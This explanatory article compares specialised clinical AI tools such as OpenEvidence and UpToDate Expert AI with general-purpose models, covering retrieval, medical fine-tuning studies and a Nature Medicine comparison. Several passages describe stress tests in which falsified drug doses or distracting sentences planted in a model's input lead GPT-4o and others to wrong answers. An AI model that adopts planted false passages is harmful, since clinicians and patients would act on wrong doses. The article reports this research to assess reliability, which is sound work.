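# Do specialised clinical AI tools outperform general-purpose models?

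## What are specialised clinical AI tools, and what are they compared with?

A specialised clinical AI tool is a product that answers health professionals' questions in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a passage, which lets it answer questions, summarise and draft. A physician types in a question about a patient and soon gets a few paragraphs with references to journals or guidelines. The obvious alternative is a general-purpose model trained for many kinds of tasks, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Palmer (2026) reports in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* that the clinical companies market their products as a solution to general models' hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements.

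Three research groups compared the two sorts of system in the summer of 2026 and came back with conflicting results. Part of the trouble is the word "specialised", which covers several properties that need not go together. (Hospitals also use AI that reads scans or predicts a single outcome. A review, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Rural Spine Care*, puts those systems in a category of their own.)

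### The products and who pays for them

OpenEvidence is the best known of the tools. Daniel Nadler and Zachary Ziegler founded the company in 2021 and, according to Contrary Research, chose to treat doctors as consumers instead of selling to hospital IT departments. US clinicians sign up for free with the identification number that the federal government issues to licensed providers. Drug and medical-device companies fund the service through advertisements, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026). This raises the concern that advertisers could influence the answers, but the company's own assurance, in its advertising policy (OpenEvidence, 2024), is that the advertising and answer systems are "fully unconnected". More recently, OpenEvidence has also begun to sign contracts with hospitals.

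OpenEvidence's answers draw on published research and guidelines. A librarians' review, *OpenEvidence* (Martyniuk and McNeil, 2026), lists licensing deals with the New England Journal of Medicine, the JAMA Network, Wiley, Cochrane (which publishes systematic reviews) and the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, whose guidelines many US oncologists follow. In September 2026 the company added OncoKB, a Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center database that shows which tumour mutations doctors can act on, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*.

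UpToDate Expert AI is made by the publisher Wolters Kluwer, which bought UpToDate in 2008, according to Contrary Research. UpToDate is a reference work that hospitals and individual doctors subscribe to; Martyniuk and McNeil give a price of $579 a year. Expert AI adds a conversational interface. Wolters Kluwer's *UpToDate Clinical Intelligence Model* describes a system that draws solely on UpToDate's own text, some 10,000 topics by 7,600 clinical experts. By November 2025 the company had added data from its drug reference, Lexidrug, since nearly 30% of clinicians' questions on UpToDate concern drugs, as HLTH (2025) reports. Expert AI therefore mostly summarises the judgment of physicians who have already weighed the studies, while OpenEvidence has to evaluate more of the studies itself.

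Doximity runs a professional network for physicians and launched its assistant, now called Doximity Ask, in 2023. In 2025 it bought Pathway, a small company with its own structured collection of guidelines, drug data and trials, which Doximity says the assistant now draws on. Individual physicians can use Ask for free. Lazarus (2026) reports in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw* that the company also includes Ask in paid contracts with more than 150 health systems.

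The remaining two tools, AMBOSS and Glass Health, get less attention in the public debate but have also been tested. AMBOSS, a study and reference platform for medical students and doctors, offers its members an AI search under the names LiSA and AI Mode. AMBOSS describes the search as a hybrid that draws on the company's curated articles and selected external sources. Glass Health, which Dereck Paul and Graham Ramsey founded in San Francisco in 2021, starts from the patient's case. According to API Evangelist's *Glass Health*, it combines a language model with physician-reviewed guidelines to produce a ranked list of possible diagnoses and a plan. It has a free tier and paid plans, and it sells access through an API, which lets other programs send it requests automatically. Other software companies can use the API to build on Glass, and researchers can use an API like this to put hundreds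 of questions to a system without typing them.

### From a dosing question to a cited answer

Most of these products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system first searches a set of documents and then writes its answer from what it found. For example, suppose a physician asks what dose of apixaban to give an 82-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation who weighs 58 kg and has a serum creatinine of 1.1 mg/dL. Apixaban is an anticoagulant that lowers the risk of stroke in patients with this heart rhythm disorder. The dose on the US label is 5 mg twice a day, halved for patients who meet at least two of three conditions: they are 80 or older, they weigh 60 kg or less, or their creatinine (a marker of kidney function) is 1.5 mg/dL or more. This patient meets the first two, so her dose is 2.5 mg twice a day.

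Long before the physician asks a question, software splits the documents into passages and computes an embedding for each, a long list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. When the question arrives, the software computes its embedding *q* and compares it with each passage's embedding *d*, usually by the cosine of the angle between them, *q·d* / (|*q*||*d*|), which is close to 1 when the two point in nearly the same direction. Many systems combine this with an ordinary keyword search, which is good at finding drug names. The software keeps the best few dozen passages, and often a second model re-ranks them and discards most of them. Ideally, the label's paragraph on dose reduction in atrial fibrillation is near the top.

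Next, the software assembles a prompt from standing instructions (answer from the passages, cite each one, say what information is missing), the numbered passages and the question, in that order. It sends the prompt to the base model, which is the language model that the product runs on, whoever made it. The base model writes the answer with passage numbers after its statements, and the software turns the numbers into links. Retrieval changes the text that the base model works from, but not what the model learned in training.

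Commercial systems add to this outline. Wolters Kluwer describes a system, preloaded with more than 250 pieces of clinical logic and instructions, that breaks the question into its core elements, works out which content it needs, evaluates the relevance of what it finds and then writes a response. OpenEvidence varies the amount of searching across a family of models it released in September 2026. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* reports that the default, Osler, answers in under five seconds. Sackett takes about 30 seconds, does more rounds of searching and is more likely to ask for clarification, while Snow takes around five minutes and returns a report. The fourth, Darwin, is open only to selected partners and researchers.

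The example also shows where the method can fail. Apixaban's label also covers the treatment of clots in the leg veins and lungs, where the rule about age, weight and creatinine does not apply. If the search returns that passage, the base model may well write "5 mg twice a day" and attach a genuine citation. Eric Oermann of NYU Langone Health, senior author of one of the three comparisons, told Palmer that these systems can retrieve the wrong references. Even when the search returns the right passage, the base model may overlook the patient's weight. Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer jumps into the AI market* relays the company's claim that closing UpToDate Expert AI off from the open web eliminates the chance of hallucination. That is hard to accept, because a model can still misread a good document after the bad ones are removed.

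A general-purpose model without a search function would answer from its training alone. A current model would probably get the apixaban rule right because it appears in so many texts, but the physician would have no passage to check the answer against. However, the chat versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini can also search the web and cite pages, so specialised tools differ from them in the collection they search and in whatever their makers have built around the search. Experiments are needed to test whether these differences improve the answers.

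### What "specialised" can mean

In the strongest sense of "specialised", the model itself has been trained on medical text in a way that general models have not. OpenEvidence makes this claim. *The AI Product Going Viral With Doctors*, published by Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, says the company trains only on peer-reviewed literature and uses an ensemble of specialised models instead of a single large one. The founding team published supporting research in April 2023, in which small models with medical training beat much larger general models of the time. Martyniuk and McNeil treat the training claim as an assertion. They note that the chief executive confirmed training on the full text of the New England Journal of Medicine, but they found it unclear whether the same holds for the other licensed content. The claim that the company trains only on peer-reviewed literature is also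 open to question, because the product drafts insurance letters and patient handouts and, according to the company, accepts questions in any language. One would not expect a model to learn these abilities from journal articles alone.

The clinical products differ from one another in how they curate sources as much as they differ from ChatGPT. UpToDate Expert AI uses only UpToDate's own content, AMBOSS combines its own articles with outside ones, and OpenEvidence draws broadly on the medical literature. The librarians asked OpenEvidence's long-report function the same question about cervical screening in April 2026 and again in May. The first report had 13 references and the second had 23, with more than 80% from American sources each time. UpToDate's article on the subject had 74 references, 68% of them American. One question is not enough to rank the two products, but it shows how much the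 evidence a user sees depends on the collection and the date.

Companies can also specialise a tool through its instructions and format. They can tell the base model to state its assumptions, mention contraindications and keep to medicine. Martyniuk and McNeil found that OpenEvidence refuses to write a poem about medicine because the request is out of scope. It also tends to answer as if the user practises in the United States, so a Canadian has to say otherwise. Anyone with access to a general-purpose model such as GPT or Claude can write similar instructions, and how much they contribute to a tool's performance is among the harder things to establish in a comparison.

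Human review can apply to a tool's source text or to its answers. At UpToDate, physicians review the text that the system draws on in advance. At Doximity, physicians review the system's answers through a programme called PeerCheck. Lazarus writes that every answer is reviewed, whereas Palmer reports that specialists review a subset. Doximity's chief executive told investors of tens of thousands of completed reviews, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Doximity CEO bullish on winning the AI market in 2026*, and for a service with this many users, that number fits Palmer's account much better. At OpenEvidence, a language model, not a physician, assigns the letter grades that the company introduced for its answers in July 2026.

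Privacy terms and links to patient records may determine which tool a hospital buys, although they are separate from the tool's medical knowledge. US law lets a hospital pass identifiable patient data to a software supplier only under a contract called a business associate agreement. OpenEvidence has offered one since April 2025, according to Contrary Research, and Doximity also advertises compliance with the law. Not all hospitals accept the offer. MaineHealth tells its doctors not to enter protected health information, according to Boing Boing. When a hospital does connect the tool to its records, details from the patient's record can be added to the doctor's question. At Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, Sacra reports, OpenEvidence can pull a patient's earlier procedures, other illnesses, medications and allergies from the record. In the apixaban example, the physician would no longer have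 to remember that the patient's weight matters or type it in.

### Two products or two kinds of model?

Medical training is the only one of these properties that belongs to the model itself. The others belong to the product around it, and a hospital or software company could add most of them to a general-purpose model. Several of the clinical companies may have done this. Wolters Kluwer describes using multiple language models and more than 30 AI agents (programs that each handle part of the job) but does not name the models. Doximity advertises "advanced medical AI", also without naming a base model. Unless companies name their models, outsiders can't rule out that a test of "clinical against general" compares one version of GPT that has medical sources and instructions with another version that lacks them. Such a test would still help a doctor choose an app, but it would provide very little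 evidence about whether medicine needs its own models.

OpenEvidence seems to be the exception, since it has released models under its own names. But in a blog post quoted by Fierce Healthcare, the company attributes the differences between them to how long each model thinks and how deeply it searches, which doesn't establish what they were developed from.

Developers of general-purpose models now offer health products too. OpenAI offers ChatGPT Health, which Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) describe in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* as a consumer-facing health assistant. OpenAI also sells ChatGPT for Healthcare to health organisations, and Anthropic sells them Claude for Healthcare. The latter two are specialised in their privacy terms but hardly in their medical training. NYU Langone gave its physicians an internal version of GPT, and the study led by Oermann later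 used 100 of their questions to it as test material. It is not obvious whether such a system should count as specialised or general-purpose.

Researchers have had easier access to general-purpose models than to clinical tools. They often compare language models using a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. MedQA, for instance, consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google provide APIs, so a researcher can run a benchmark of thousands of questions overnight. The clinical companies typically have not provided them, and Oermann's team had to type every question into OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI by hand. This keeps samples small and slows the work, while the products can change soon after results are published. Osler replaced OpenEvidence's previous default model only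 weeks after the summer's comparisons appeared, so those results are for the older model.

### What clinicians ask

Until recently, nobody outside the companies knew much about how doctors used these tools. On 15 October 2026, the medical journal JAMA published a study by Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues of questions that US clinicians had asked OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) puts the totals at about 271 million questions from 952,008 verified clinicians, 556,200 of them physicians. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that the platform grew from 355 monthly active users at the start of the period to 703,265 at the end. The heaviest users, by questions per month, were nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Physicians within ten years of graduation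 were over-represented by a factor of about two and a half relative to their share of the workforce.

Clinical decisions accounted for 51.9% of the questions. Treatment and management made up 33.1% of physicians' questions and diagnosis 13.9%, according to Jeannot (2026) in *OpenEvidence*, a commentary for Swiss doctors. A language model sorted the questions, so the exact percentages are less reliable than their rough size, but the gap between treatment and diagnosis is wide. Jeannot concludes that because most published evaluations test diagnosis and examination questions, they provide the least evidence about choosing treatments and doses, which is what physicians use the tool for most.

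Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, the company it describes. The JAMA Network, which published the study in one of its journals, also licenses the full text of JAMA and its sister journals to the platform, according to AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*. However, researchers at Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital led the work, with federal funding. The study counted users, which leaves less room for favourable judgment than rating answers would. It did not measure whether the answers were right or what happened to the patients.

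Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of questions fell outside the field of the clinician who asked. The highest figure, for emergency medicine, is probably inflated, because looking up a heart drug is ordinary work for an emergency physician. But even in the specialty with the lowest figure, about one question in three concerned another field, where clinicians are least likely to notice that an answer is wrong.

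## Why might a purpose-built tool do better, and why might it do worse?

A clinical AI tool can differ from a general-purpose model in its training, the text it searches and its instructions, and each difference could make its answers better or worse. The companies behind tools such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI disclose little about them, so researchers have mostly studied the effects of these differences in downloadable models, or in GPT and Claude through their APIs, rather than in the clinical products themselves.

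### Medical training

Medical training clearly helped while language models were small. Early biomedical models such as PubMedBERT and BioGPT had an "unambiguous advantage", as Nori, Lee and colleagues recount in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023). The advantage faded as general models grew. PubMedGPT, which learned only from biomedical abstracts and papers, held the record on MedQA at 50.3%. Google's Flan-PaLM, a general model 200 times its size, then scored 67.6%, as Singhal, Azizi and colleagues reported in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (2023). Size also mattered within Google's model family, where the smallest version of Flan-PaLM's underlying model did only slightly better than guessing. This shift was already under way when OpenEvidence's founders published their research on small medical models in early 2023.

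By May 2023, Google's medical model, Med-PaLM 2, had scored 86.5%. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) describes three changes from the model's predecessor. Google started from a better base model, fine-tuned it (continued its training on about 193,000 medical questions with answers) and ran it up to 44 times per question. Because Google made these changes together, the score doesn't show how much the fine-tuning contributed. The same paper lists 86.1% for the base version of GPT-4, which had no medical fine-tuning.

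In November 2023 Nori's team, most of them at Microsoft, raised GPT-4's score on MedQA from 81.4% with a simpler prompt to 90.2%, without changing the model. Their method, Medprompt, starts from MedQA's practice questions. GPT-4 writes out its reasoning for each one, and the software keeps only the reasoning that ends in the correct answer. For every test question, the software finds the five most similar practice questions and puts them in the prompt with their reasoning. GPT-4 then answers five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most frequent answer counts. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had an interest in this result. GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2 also had different base models, so comparing them could not isolate the effect of medical training. But the result did show that a general model could overtake a specialised one with methods whose only medical content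 was the practice questions.

A cleaner experiment compares a medical model with the general model its developers started from. Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, did this for seven pairs. The medical versions had typically gone through continued pretraining, in which a finished model is trained further to predict the next word in PubMed articles or guidelines. The researchers picked the best prompt for each model separately, from up to 110 combinations of wording and examples, and counted a win only if the difference was statistically significant. The medical models won 12.1% of the comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%.

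*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024), an extended study, added questions about real clinical notes. On those questions, the medical models won 26.7% of the comparisons and lost 56.7%. When the researchers fine-tuned both models in each pair on the test tasks, the medical versions did better on questions of medical knowledge, but only by 1.6% on average, and they showed no advantage on clinical notes. One plausible reason is that the general models had already been trained on much of the same literature.

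*Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models* (Dorfner, Dada and colleagues, 2024) tested models on journal case challenges that the medical models had probably not trained on. On cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical version of Meta's Llama 3, scored 30%, against 64.3% for Llama 3 itself. The larger versions, with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), scored about the same, at 74.1% and 74.6%. But another medical model, Med42-70B, beat its general counterpart by 13 points.

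The most worrying result for clinicians came from a test using questions about fictional patient records. One part checks whether a model recognises that the record does not contain the answer. The general 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 91.7% on this part, while its medical version scored 62.9%. Dorfner and colleagues suspect catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier abilities.

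Some of the worst scores probably reflect formatting problems more than poor medical knowledge. One small medical model got 2.3% on multiple-choice cases, far below what guessing would give, which suggests that it often failed to produce a readable answer. But formatting can't explain everything, because Jeong's team got similar results when they forced each model to choose a letter.

Newer medical models have done better. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models on up to 30 benchmarks and found that six recent medical models mostly outperformed their base models. One of them, Baichuan-M3, had a slightly lower average win rate against other models than its base on tasks with checkable answers (0.598 compared with 0.603), but a higher one on open-ended tasks, which language models graded (0.568 compared with 0.516). *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026)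 reports relative gains of about 17% and 20% for two small medical models.

These gains may be somewhat inflated. Warner and colleagues chose one prompt per benchmark for all models, and Jeong's team had shown that this practice can make medical training look better than it is. Eight of the benchmarks also come with public training questions, which a medical model may have been trained on.

Even if the gains are real, they did not make medical models the highest scorers. Gemini 3 Pro Preview led Medmarks on checkable tasks, and GPT-5.2 led on open-ended ones. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Qwen3-8B, a small general model with no medical tuning, had the highest average. *Small LLMs for Medical NLP* (2026) reports the same pattern in Italian. Fine-tuning helped models with one or two billion parameters, even on datasets they had not trained on, but they still scored below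 a general model with 32 billion.

Medical training therefore looks most useful to hospitals that have to run a small model on their own computers. It is a weaker reason to prefer a medical model to the largest GPT or Gemini models, and none of these pairs included a base model of that class. Models trained on hospital records may be an exception, since privacy rules keep most records out of general training data. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) reports that during medical pretraining, a model's style adapts quickly and its factual knowledge more slowly, so a lightly trained model could sound like a clinician well before its medical knowledge exceeds that of its base model.

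### Retrieval

Retrieval can supply facts that are too recent or too rare for a model to have learned, or that are behind a paywall. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured both the benefit and the risk of retrieval with 1,294 questions in six domains. In 249 of them, the answer was a drug dose from a page of UpToDate. GPT-4o got 57.8% of these right from memory and 86.3% with the correct passage in the prompt, so it still got about one in seven wrong with the passage. On news from March 2024, which it had not learned in training, its accuracy rose from 8.8% to 97.1%.

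The researchers then falsified the passages. They multiplied each dose by factors from 0.1 to 10 and altered names, dates and places to similarly varying degrees. GPT-4o adopted the false answer 60.8% of the time when its own answer had been right and the passage was wrong. Claude Opus, then Anthropic's largest model, did so 31.3% of the time. GPT-4o accepted the correction 90.3% of the time when it had been wrong and the passage was right. On average, the models followed a passage more often if its figure was close to their own, and if they had assigned a low probability to their own answer.

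One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders. The correct answer was 30 mg.

| Daily maximum in the passage | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| no passage | 20 mg |
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (correct) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

The usual daily maximum for olanzapine tablets is 20 mg, so GPT-4o had probably given the limit for another use of the drug. The correct passage changed its answer to 30 mg. The passage with 45 mg turned an answer that was too cautious into one that was 50% too high. GPT-4o kept its answer of 20 mg when the passage gave an absurd dose, but also when it gave 12 mg, which is closer to 20 than 45 is, so the model only tends to adopt figures closer to its own. A physician who checked the source would have found that the answers of 30 mg and 45 mg both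 matched it.

The more questions a base model can already answer correctly, the more accurate the search has to be to help. Suppose a model answers a share *p* of questions correctly from memory, and the search returns a correct passage a share *r* of the time. At GPT-4o's rates, retrieval corrects about 0.90 × *r*(1 − *p*) of all answers and spoils about 0.61 × (1 − *r*)*p*. With *p* at 0.58, GPT-4o's level on drug doses, corrections outnumber spoiled answers once *r* passes roughly 0.5. With *p* at 0.95, *r* has to exceed about 0.93. This calculation is crude, because a model that answers more questions correctly is usually also more confident and changes its answers less often. But it suggests how a search engine that helps a weak model could make a strong one less accurate.

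Wu and colleagues planted far more errors than any real collection would contain, and a curated reference work has few wrong doses. In practice, a tool is more likely to retrieve a passage that is true but irrelevant, like the paragraph on leg clots in the apixaban example. Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of irrelevant text in *Medical large language models are easily distracted*. (Their senior author, Eric Oermann, later led the NYU Langone comparison.) They took MedQA questions and added a sentence to each, using a term from one of the wrong options in an unrelated context. In one question, the model has to identify the kind of virus causing a six-year-old boy's painful urination and red urine. In the added sentence, the patient jokes that a mystery novel's plot is "as twisted as a single-stranded DNA". This led GPT-4o to choose the wrong answer, the single-stranded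 DNA virus.

Accuracy fell by 1.3 to 17.9 percentage points, depending on the model and the kind of distraction. When the added sentences used medical words in a non-medical sense, as in the boy's joke, proprietary models lost 3.8 points on average, general open models 10.9 and medically fine-tuned ones 10.0. Neither fine-tuning nor an instruction to ignore irrelevant information gave clear protection. *Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models on the self-assessment* (2025) reports the same pattern for neurosurgery board questions, where every model lost accuracy.

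Vishwanath's team also replaced the distractions with the paragraph from *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, a standard textbook, whose embedding was closest to the question's. Most models scored lower, with changes ranging from a loss of 10.3 points to a gain of 1.9. This test puts retrieval at a greater disadvantage than a commercial product would. The researchers used the whole exam case as the search query, and no second model checked whether the paragraph was relevant. An exam case also tends to include the details needed to solve it, which leaves a textbook little to add. ClashEval favours retrieval, because Wu and colleagues generated every question from the passage they later supplied. Clinicians' real questions probably fall between the two.

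The product's design also affects the risk. In ClashEval, GPT-4 followed passages more readily when told to use nothing else than when allowed to use its judgment. So a company that promises answers only from vetted text gives up some of the base model's ability to reject a bad passage. Supplying more passages has mixed effects. With five passages instead of one, GPT-4o adopted false answers less often (38%, down from 58% in that run), but Claude Opus got fewer doses right (71.9%, down from 82.7%), even though the correct passage was among the five.

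*MedMeta* (2026) tested medical training and retrieval together by having models write the conclusions of meta-analyses, which are studies that pool the results of earlier ones. Without the source material, Google's medical model MedGemma did better than its general counterpart Gemma, at least when language models graded the answers. When both had the source material, neither expert nor language-model grading showed a significant difference. Medical training may therefore add little to a tool that searches before every answer.

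### Instructions and format

The best evidence that a company can tune a system to its users without changing the base model comes from Google's first medical model, Med-PaLM. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues trained only a numerical prefix for Flan-PaLM's prompt, using a few example answers that clinicians had prepared. Other clinicians then rated answers to 140 health questions from the public, without knowing where each answer came from. With the prefix, the share of answers that agreed with scientific consensus rose from 61.9% to 92.6%, the share that omitted important information fell from 47.6% to 15.3%, and the share that could lead to harm fell from 29.7% to 5.9%.

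However, the share of answers with incorrect or inappropriate content rose from 16.1% to 18.7%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the tuned model wrote longer answers, which leave out less but have more room for mistakes. Only one clinician rated each answer, so small differences like this one may be noise. Still, a similar change in a clinical tool could improve its score on a test that counts omissions and worsen it on one that counts false statements.

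Instructions can also draw on a specialist's knowledge of what colleagues need. Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, built a system that searches PubMed, discards irrelevant abstracts, summarises the rest and combines the summaries. A headache specialist helped refine the prompts to make the system favour stronger types of study, cite original research over narrative reviews, and state the names, doses and routes of drugs. Ten specialists rated the usefulness of the results from 1 to 10. The system averaged 7.34 when it ran on Claude Sonnet, 6.60 on GPT-4o and 6.12 on Llama 3.1, while summaries by the specialists themselves averaged 8.14. The raters still found misread studies and missing references. The base model evidently made a difference, but we can't tell how much the specialist's instructions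 contributed because no version was tested without them.

It is also unclear how long a company can keep an advantage that depends on prompts. Nori and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 83.8% on MedQA when prompted with worked examples by clinical experts and 86.9% with examples it had written itself.

Layout may be a more durable strength, because it depends on knowing how clinicians read. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), the paediatrician Joel Selanikio says that OpenEvidence gives better answers than the leading general models, partly because of its clinician-oriented layout and its references. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes difficult cases to a general model. These are only two users, but Rodman's habit fits the experiments, since one good passage can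 confirm a dose, whereas a difficult case requires weighing many facts at once.

### The argument from scale

General models have long improved at medicine just by becoming larger and more capable. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher, told Spichak that general models often outperform smaller bespoke ones once they are large and complex enough to take in specialist data. In Medmarks, larger models tended to rank higher, and the average win rate rose from 0.373 for the smallest models to 0.645 for those available only through an API. Vishwanath's team found that more accurate models were also harder to distract. A developer of general models can spread the cost of such a model over customers in every field, while a clinical company has to recover its costs from customers in medicine alone.

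A medical model is also always at risk of being a generation behind general models. Jeong's team describe a pattern in which developers release a better general model and a medical version follows. Retraining takes so many resources that *Training-Free Adaptation of New-Generation LLMs using Legacy Clinical Models* (2026) proposes using older clinical models to adapt new general ones without retraining.

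This argument assumes that general models will keep improving with scale. If those gains shrink, a clinical company that works on its sources and instructions has time to catch up or pull ahead. MedQA can't show whether this is happening, because the best models already score so high that even a much more capable model could add little. MedXpertQA, a benchmark of expert-level questions, is more informative because the models in Medmarks averaged only about 24% on it, which left larger models plenty of room to improve. Gains could also shrink sooner for some questions than for others. Once every model gives the standard doses correctly, a larger one has no advantage on those questions, and a physician might reasonably choose a tool by the quality of its references.

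A clinical company can also avoid competing with general models by moving its product to each new one. It can keep its document collection and most of its instructions, whereas it would have to repeat any medical training. Such a switch can matter a lot, as the headache system's usefulness differed by more than a point between the best and worst base models. However, the company would have to retest the product each time. GPT-4o led a popular ranking of general chatbots in June 2024, but in ClashEval it was about twice as likely as Claude Opus to abandon a right answer when shown a false passage.

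A tool that keeps up in this way should at least match its base model, provided that retrieval corrects more answers than it makes wrong. This becomes harder as base models improve, because they leave fewer wrong answers to correct. The tool's most secure advantage is on facts that the base model could not have learned, such as a guideline from last month or a text that only the company has licensed.

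## How did general-purpose models beat two clinical tools in the Nature Medicine study?

Nature Medicine published *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* on 12 June 2026. Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health compared two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general-purpose models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general-purpose models scored higher on all three tests: 500 exam questions from MedQA, 500 prompts from HealthBench (OpenAI's public benchmark of health conversations) and 100 questions from the hospital's clinicians. Their lead ranged from about three exam questions in 500 to more than 20 percentage points in an early round of HealthBench.

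Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) posted the first version of the study in December 2025 as *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. It tested older models than the published version and used only the two public benchmarks. The journal has released the reviewers' reports and the team's replies as a *Peer Review File*, which also gives the dates of the tests.

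| System | Preprint | Published study |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-5, August 2025 version | GPT-5.2, February 2026 |
| Gemini | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, November 2025 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, February 2026 |
| Claude | Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 version | Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
| OpenEvidence | September 2025 | September 2025 for the public benchmarks, February 2026 for the clinicians' questions |
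| UpToDate Expert AI | November 2025 | November 2025 for the public benchmarks, February 2026 for the clinicians' questions |

For MedQA and HealthBench, the team replaced all three general models with newer ones but kept the clinical tools' answers from the previous autumn. This gave the general models three to five extra months of development. The extra time can't fully explain their lead, because they were already ahead in the preprint.

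### Exam questions and health conversations

In the preprint, GPT-5 answered 481 of the 500 MedQA questions correctly (96.2%), Gemini 473, Claude 457, OpenEvidence 448 and UpToDate Expert AI 442. In the published study, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about 39 more correctly than OpenEvidence, but Claude Opus 4.6 answered about three more.

The team used McNemar's test to check whether differences like these could be due to chance. The test counts only the questions that exactly one of two systems got right, and gives the probability that a fair coin would split them at least as unevenly. Suppose Claude got three questions right that OpenEvidence missed, and OpenEvidence got none right that Claude missed. A fair coin lands on the same side three times in a row with a probability of 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25, far above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. If OpenEvidence also got some questions right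 that Claude missed, a three-question lead would be a more even split, and the probability would be higher. A lead of three questions therefore can't be statistically significant.

Gemini's lead over OpenEvidence is very unlikely to be due to chance. OpenEvidence missed about 52 questions and Gemini missed about 13. Even if OpenEvidence had answered all 13 of those correctly, Gemini alone would have been right on 52 questions and OpenEvidence alone on 13. Two equally accurate models would almost never produce a split that uneven.

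MedQA therefore shows that Gemini beat OpenEvidence, but not that general models as a class beat clinical tools. The test also seems a poor way to rank models this good. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a smaller and older model than Opus 4.6, scored nine questions higher than the same set of OpenEvidence answers.

The general models had a much bigger lead on HealthBench. Physicians wrote the criteria for each HealthBench prompt, and a language model scores answers against them. In the preprint, GPT-5 earned 97.0% of the available points, Gemini 90.5%, Claude 87.7%, UpToDate Expert AI 75.2% and OpenEvidence 74.3%. The clinical tools came last or tied for last in all seven of the benchmark's themes, which include emergency referrals and answering under uncertainty.

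Vishwanath and colleagues also compared the clinical tools and the general models on five aspects of their answers. The general models did significantly better on completeness, communication and awareness of context, but not on accuracy or following instructions. With only two clinical tools and three general models, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference in accuracy. Still, the pattern suggests that much of the HealthBench gap came from what the clinical tools left out and how they wrote, rather than from false statements.

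Comparing the tools on writing style is questionable because HealthBench includes conversations with members of the public, who are not the clinical tools' intended users. In *Benchmark bickering*, the epidemiologist Kucharski describes a case, publicised by OpenEvidence, in which its answer scored 20% worse because it lacked a particular email header. That deduction was unreasonable, but one example can't explain a gap of more than 20 points, and HealthBench also tests more than style, such as knowing when to send someone to the emergency department.

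### What the reviewers objected to

Two anonymous reviewers read the first version for Nature Medicine. One thought publishing the result was important but wanted more discussion of the benchmarks' limits. The other wrote that the problems "cannot be resolved through incremental revision alone".

Both reviewers were concerned about OpenAI's role. The company had created HealthBench, its GPT-5 came first on it, and its GPT-4.1 did all the grading. Even if GPT-5 had never seen the questions, OpenAI may have trained it to give the kind of answer the benchmark rewards. In response, the team replaced GPT-4.1 with a panel of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which decided each point by majority vote. GPT's lead over the next system was 6.5 points in the preprint and about nine in the published study, although the models had also changed. Favouritism by an OpenAI grader is therefore unlikely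 to be the main reason GPT came first. However, the panel consisted of the same three general-purpose models being tested and included neither clinical tool.

The reviewers also raised the possibility of contamination, meaning that the models had seen the test questions or answers during training. MedQA and HealthBench are both public, and one reviewer thought it highly likely that the models had seen them. The same reviewer pointed out that such tests partly measure how new a model is, since newer models have had more opportunity to learn the benchmark. The general models also had web search switched on in the published study, so they could in principle have looked up MedQA questions during the test. However, the clinical tools' base models may have seen the same questions in training, so contamination would not necessarily favour only the general models.

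Critics also objected that the team had used APIs for the general models but typed its questions into the clinical tools' websites. A website can add hidden instructions or shorten answers, and these effects are hard to separate from the quality of the model. The team replied that the clinical companies offered no API. Hospitals often use GPT, Gemini and Claude through APIs, so the comparison is realistic for them. It is less realistic for a doctor who uses the ChatGPT app, which has its own hidden instructions.

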